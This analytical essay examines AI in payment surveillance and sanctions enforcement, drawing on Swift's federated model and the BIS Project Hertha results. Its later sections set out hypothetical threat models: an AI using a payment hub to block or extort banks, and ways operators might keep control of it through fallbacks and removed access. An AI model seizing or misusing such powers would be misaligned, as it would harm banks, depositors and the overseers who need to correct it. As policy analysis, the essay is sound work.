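Swift (2024) announced in October 2024 that it would add AI to a fraud-detection service used mainly by small and medium-sized institutions. Since January 2025 the service has used pseudonymised data from billions of transactions on Swift's network to flag unusual payments while there is still time to act.

Swift (2025) then reported an experiment with 13 institutions on a way to train a model on many banks' records without collecting them. According to Google Cloud, a partner in the experiment, each bank receives a copy of Swift's initial model and trains it on its own encrypted records. The bank then sends back only the changes to the model, which a central server combines into a shared version. A hub can therefore improve its detection without seeing more of anyone's data. But whoever runs the server can influence what every participating bank treats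 as suspicious.

The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift gave no false-alarm rate, which matters because a model can catch more frauds simply by flagging many more payments. The participants used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift planned a second phase with real ones.

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, gives much better information about errors. (This BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and not the American export bureau.) The researchers simulated a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions, 1.8 million accounts and 2,000 money-laundering schemes. Each bank's model saw everything about the bank's own customers. The payment system's model saw payments between all the banks, but only their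 time, amount and purpose and a code for each party. The models flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, with these results:

| Share of illicit accounts found | Known kinds of scheme | New kinds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

The hub's wide view was slightly less useful than the banks' detailed one, and combining the two gave a modest improvement. The combination helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at several banks. The payment system's model also needed confirmed past cases to learn from, and without them it found only 6% of the illicit accounts. This is a serious problem for sanctions work, because confirmed cases are few and reflect what investigators already knew to look for.

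Hertha left out company accounts, foreign payment systems and sanctions lists, so it is a weak guide to shell companies in Dubai. Its models were built to sort transactions and could not investigate a company as a general-purpose AI agent might. In Hertha's design, the payment system sends banks a risk score, and the banks decide whether to investigate.

Other projects are moving towards real data. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Keystone* built a prototype that helps payment system operators analyse messages in the richer format that Swift now uses. PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (November 2026) reported that five banks in Singapore had begun pooling transaction data to identify scams.

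Some AI tools already both monitor transactions and block them, within narrow limits. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) mentions tools that stop a payment in real time when a customer's cryptocurrency wallet seems to be dealing with a scam website. It also says financial institutions have used language models to automate sanctions checks and are experimenting with them to draft suspicious activity reports. However, staff may be unable to explain a model's decision to a customer or regulator. Past transaction data may also reflect the biases of earlier enforcement, which the model then learns.

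### Why most alarms would be false

Warning signs for shell companies can flag more innocent firms than guilty ones, and the problem is worse for individual payments, because a smaller share of them is illicit. Suppose a hub carries 50 million messages, about a third more than SWIFT's daily average in 2020, and 500 of them are illicit. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of the illicit messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 495 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be right. If a person needed ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take more than 1,000 people a full working day.

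Half of the alarms would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged about one innocent message in 100,000, a hundredth of the earlier rate.

Hertha's results look much better than this because illicit accounts were far more common in its data. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were legitimate. The published figures imply that this list caught about 9% of the illicit accounts and wrongly flagged roughly one legitimate account in 10,000. At the same rates, the hub in the example would get 45 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

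Linking messages to the firms that sent them could help a lot. Suppose that the 500 illicit messages come from 20 firms, the other messages come from about two million innocent firms, and every firm sends 25 messages. If the system flags a firm only when at least three of its messages raise an alarm, it will catch nearly all of the 20 evaders. The number of innocent firms it flags depends on whether false alarms occur at random or repeatedly affect the same firms.

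| Where the false alarms fall | Innocent firms flagged | Share of flagged firms that are evaders |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 5 | About 80% |
| 10% on the same few firms, the rest at random | About 200 | About 9% |
| All on the same firms | About 2,000 | About 1% |

In practice, false alarms probably cluster around particular firms. If a Turkish electronics exporter has lawful customers in Central Asia, the detector will register an anomaly every time one of them pays. Counting more of the exporter's payments then raises the system's confidence without improving its accuracy. Links between firms can also mislead, as links between Bitcoin addresses did.

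Evidence from outside the payment system, such as a firm's owners, customs records and website, can separate such an exporter from an evader. At an hour per firm, one person would need about a year to check 2,020 firms. An AI agent could do much of that in a day, and this may be where AI would help most. If the check kept 90% of the evaders and cleared 99% of the innocent firms, it would leave 18 evaders and about 20 innocent firms. Investigators could work well from that list, but it would be a poor basis for automatic blocking because more than half of the firms on it would be innocent.

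Evaders would try to defeat the check. The U.S. Treasury reports that criminals have opened accounts with false identities that they probably produced with AI. Evaders could also use AI to invent a trading history for a shell company, perhaps more easily than they could fake a customs record.

### Which delays AI could remove

Software can analyse a payment in seconds, but analysis accounts for only part of the time that sanctions take. The judgements in the last column below are rough.

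| Delay | What took the time | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC's review of Huawei, late 2016 to mid-2017 | More than 292,000 emails, years of transactions and over 100 interviews | Most of the reading, few of the interviews |
| FBME's ban, almost 33 months after the finding | Public comments, two rounds of rule-making and a lawsuit | A little, by helping to draft replies |
| SWIFT's suspension of Iranian banks in 2018, about six months | An American deadline and a decision by the hub | Hardly |
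| The first major relief for Rusal, 17 days | Learning about the damage, lobbying and a political decision | The learning, in part |
| Access to European SWIFT messages | Monthly requests, which Europol takes about two days to check | Only the paperwork |
| The listing of Naba Alzaki, a year after its last known payment | Unknown | Unknown |

Bank reports also add delay. An American bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it detects the activity, so a payment may be a month old before an algorithm at FinCEN can analyze it. Faster analysis at FinCEN would make little difference unless banks also reported sooner or gave it direct access to payment data.

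AI could probably save OFAC weeks on a typical case by searching company registers, translating documents and drafting the evidentiary memorandum. Legal review and final approval would still take time. Officials may also delay a listing deliberately, for example to avoid upsetting an ally during negotiations.

Governments can remove legal delays, as Congress did in the fentanyl law. If AI made the analysis much faster, officials would have a stronger argument for removing other reviews, because those would then account for most of the waiting. But the reviews catch mistakes, as the judge's review did in FBME's case.

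### Blocking, watching and blocking again

The argument for a large gain starts with the delays between agencies. Today a bank sees a payment, reports it weeks later, and waits for FinCEN to notice a pattern and for OFAC to list the company. By then the owners may have moved to another company. A single AI that could both read a hub's traffic and block payments would not have to pass cases between offices. It could block a shell company in Hong Kong, detect a new company that starts paying the same firm in Dubai, and hold the new company's first payment while it checks the owners. If the new company stopped paying too, the AI could look for the next route.

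A controller could also learn from the effects of its own decisions. Payment records were a poor guide to which smelters depended on Rusal, but they might have shown within days that customers had stopped paying for deliveries they were still allowed to receive. OFAC could have used that warning to correct its licences sooner.

In most of these cases, an AI would not need to react within seconds. A shell company may take weeks to open its next account, so a daily check would catch it almost as well as an instant one. Speed matters more for cryptocurrency, because a thief can convert a stablecoin before its issuer freezes it, as happened with Grinex's money.

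Stablecoin issuers could also combine the two powers most easily, because they can already read a public ledger and freeze their own tokens. According to the U.S. Treasury, OFAC and FinCEN are writing rules under the GENIUS Act that will require American issuers to have sanctions compliance programmes and keep records of their tests and audits. An issuer could let an AI freeze suspicious wallets as part of its programme. The AI would then control the use of that one token, although managers and courts could still overrule it.

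An AI that acted quickly could do serious harm before anyone stepped in. An accusation alone started the run on Banco Delta Asia. If an AI blocked a bank by mistake and corrected itself an hour later, it might restore the payments but not the depositors' confidence. An AI that learned by trial and error would be experimenting with payments to workers and suppliers.

The value of combining the powers also depends on the controller's goal. Sanctions officials need surveillance because evaders hide. An AI that wanted to extort money or concessions could threaten a well-known bank, which it wouldn't have to search for. The power of denial would be worth a lot to it even without surveillance, much as the American threat to foreign banks in December 2023 worked without officials knowing the banks' customers in detail. Surveillance would still help by showing when the bank had large payments due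 and whether it was preparing another way to make them. But by the formula for complementarity, the extra value of having both powers could be smaller for extortion than for catching evaders.

### Could people take the power back?

Like the governments that Farrell and Newman describe, an AI can block a payment only if banks and hubs carry out its decisions. Bankers who received a strange order from an AI could refuse it, ask a court to intervene or call the Treasury.

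Much of this obedience is already automatic, however. According to the U.S. Treasury, once OFAC's staff have entered a name, its case system automatically creates and publishes the sanctions list in formats that other computers can read. If an AI could add a name without approval, many banks' screening software might block someone before any banker had considered whether the listing made sense. This is conjecture, and a bizarre listing would probably last hours rather than weeks, because the victim would complain and OFAC could remove the name.

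Operators can also take away an AI's access, which is a strong safeguard while they have another way to screen payments. If they don't, they may have to choose between leaving a suspect system running and stopping payments that the law requires them to check. The Treasury's report to Congress describes the cost of running older rule-based systems alongside AI, and suggests that clearer standards could let institutions drop the older systems. That would save money but remove the most obvious fallback. A bank could reduce the risk by keeping the old system ready and practising switching back to it.

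Users can also leave the hub, as some Russian importers did by netting, though a large bank would find it much harder to give up dollars. Frequent arbitrary blocking would therefore weaken the AI's power over time. The danger would be greatest in the first days, before users could arrange alternatives.

Payment records also don't show what people intend, since a $50m payment from one trading company to another may be for a lawful sale. An AI could make better guesses if it also read emails, shipping records and company files, as HSBC's investigators did with Huawei. But much of its advantage would then come from those other records, and the hub's own data would matter less.

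### Would it be decisive?

Writers who disagree about whether an AI could gain decisive power mostly discuss AI in general, so applying their arguments to payment hubs is conjecture. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine much more intelligent than people might gain a large enough advantage to dominate the world. Such an AI might value a payment hub as a source of information and a way to obstruct opponents. It would presumably need other abilities to take and keep control of the hub, and those might matter more than the hub itself.

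*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could help a small group seize power by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation the group would otherwise need. In a sanctions office, an AI could replace the analysts who might refuse to build a case against a political opponent. A leader with legal authority over the hub could then order an obedient AI to cut off newspapers, donors and rival parties, and banks would have to comply until a court intervened.

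Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability does not by itself give an AI power, and that people can limit what AI systems are permitted to do. The systems at FinCEN and Swift fit this view, since they flag reports or payments and leave the decision to staff or banks. The argument is less reassuring if a government or hub chooses to grant an AI both powers because it wants faster results.

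Controlling one hub probably would not give an AI lasting, decisive power. An AI that controlled every dollar payment could cause a severe financial crisis, but soldiers, power stations and courts would not stop working at once, and officials could order banks to ignore it. It would be much more powerful if it also controlled the main alternatives, as the model by Clayton and colleagues implies. An AI that ran both the dollar system and its Chinese rival would leave its victims far fewer other ways to make payments. For that to happen, the US and China would first have to trust the same AI with their payments, or fail to notice that it had taken control of them.
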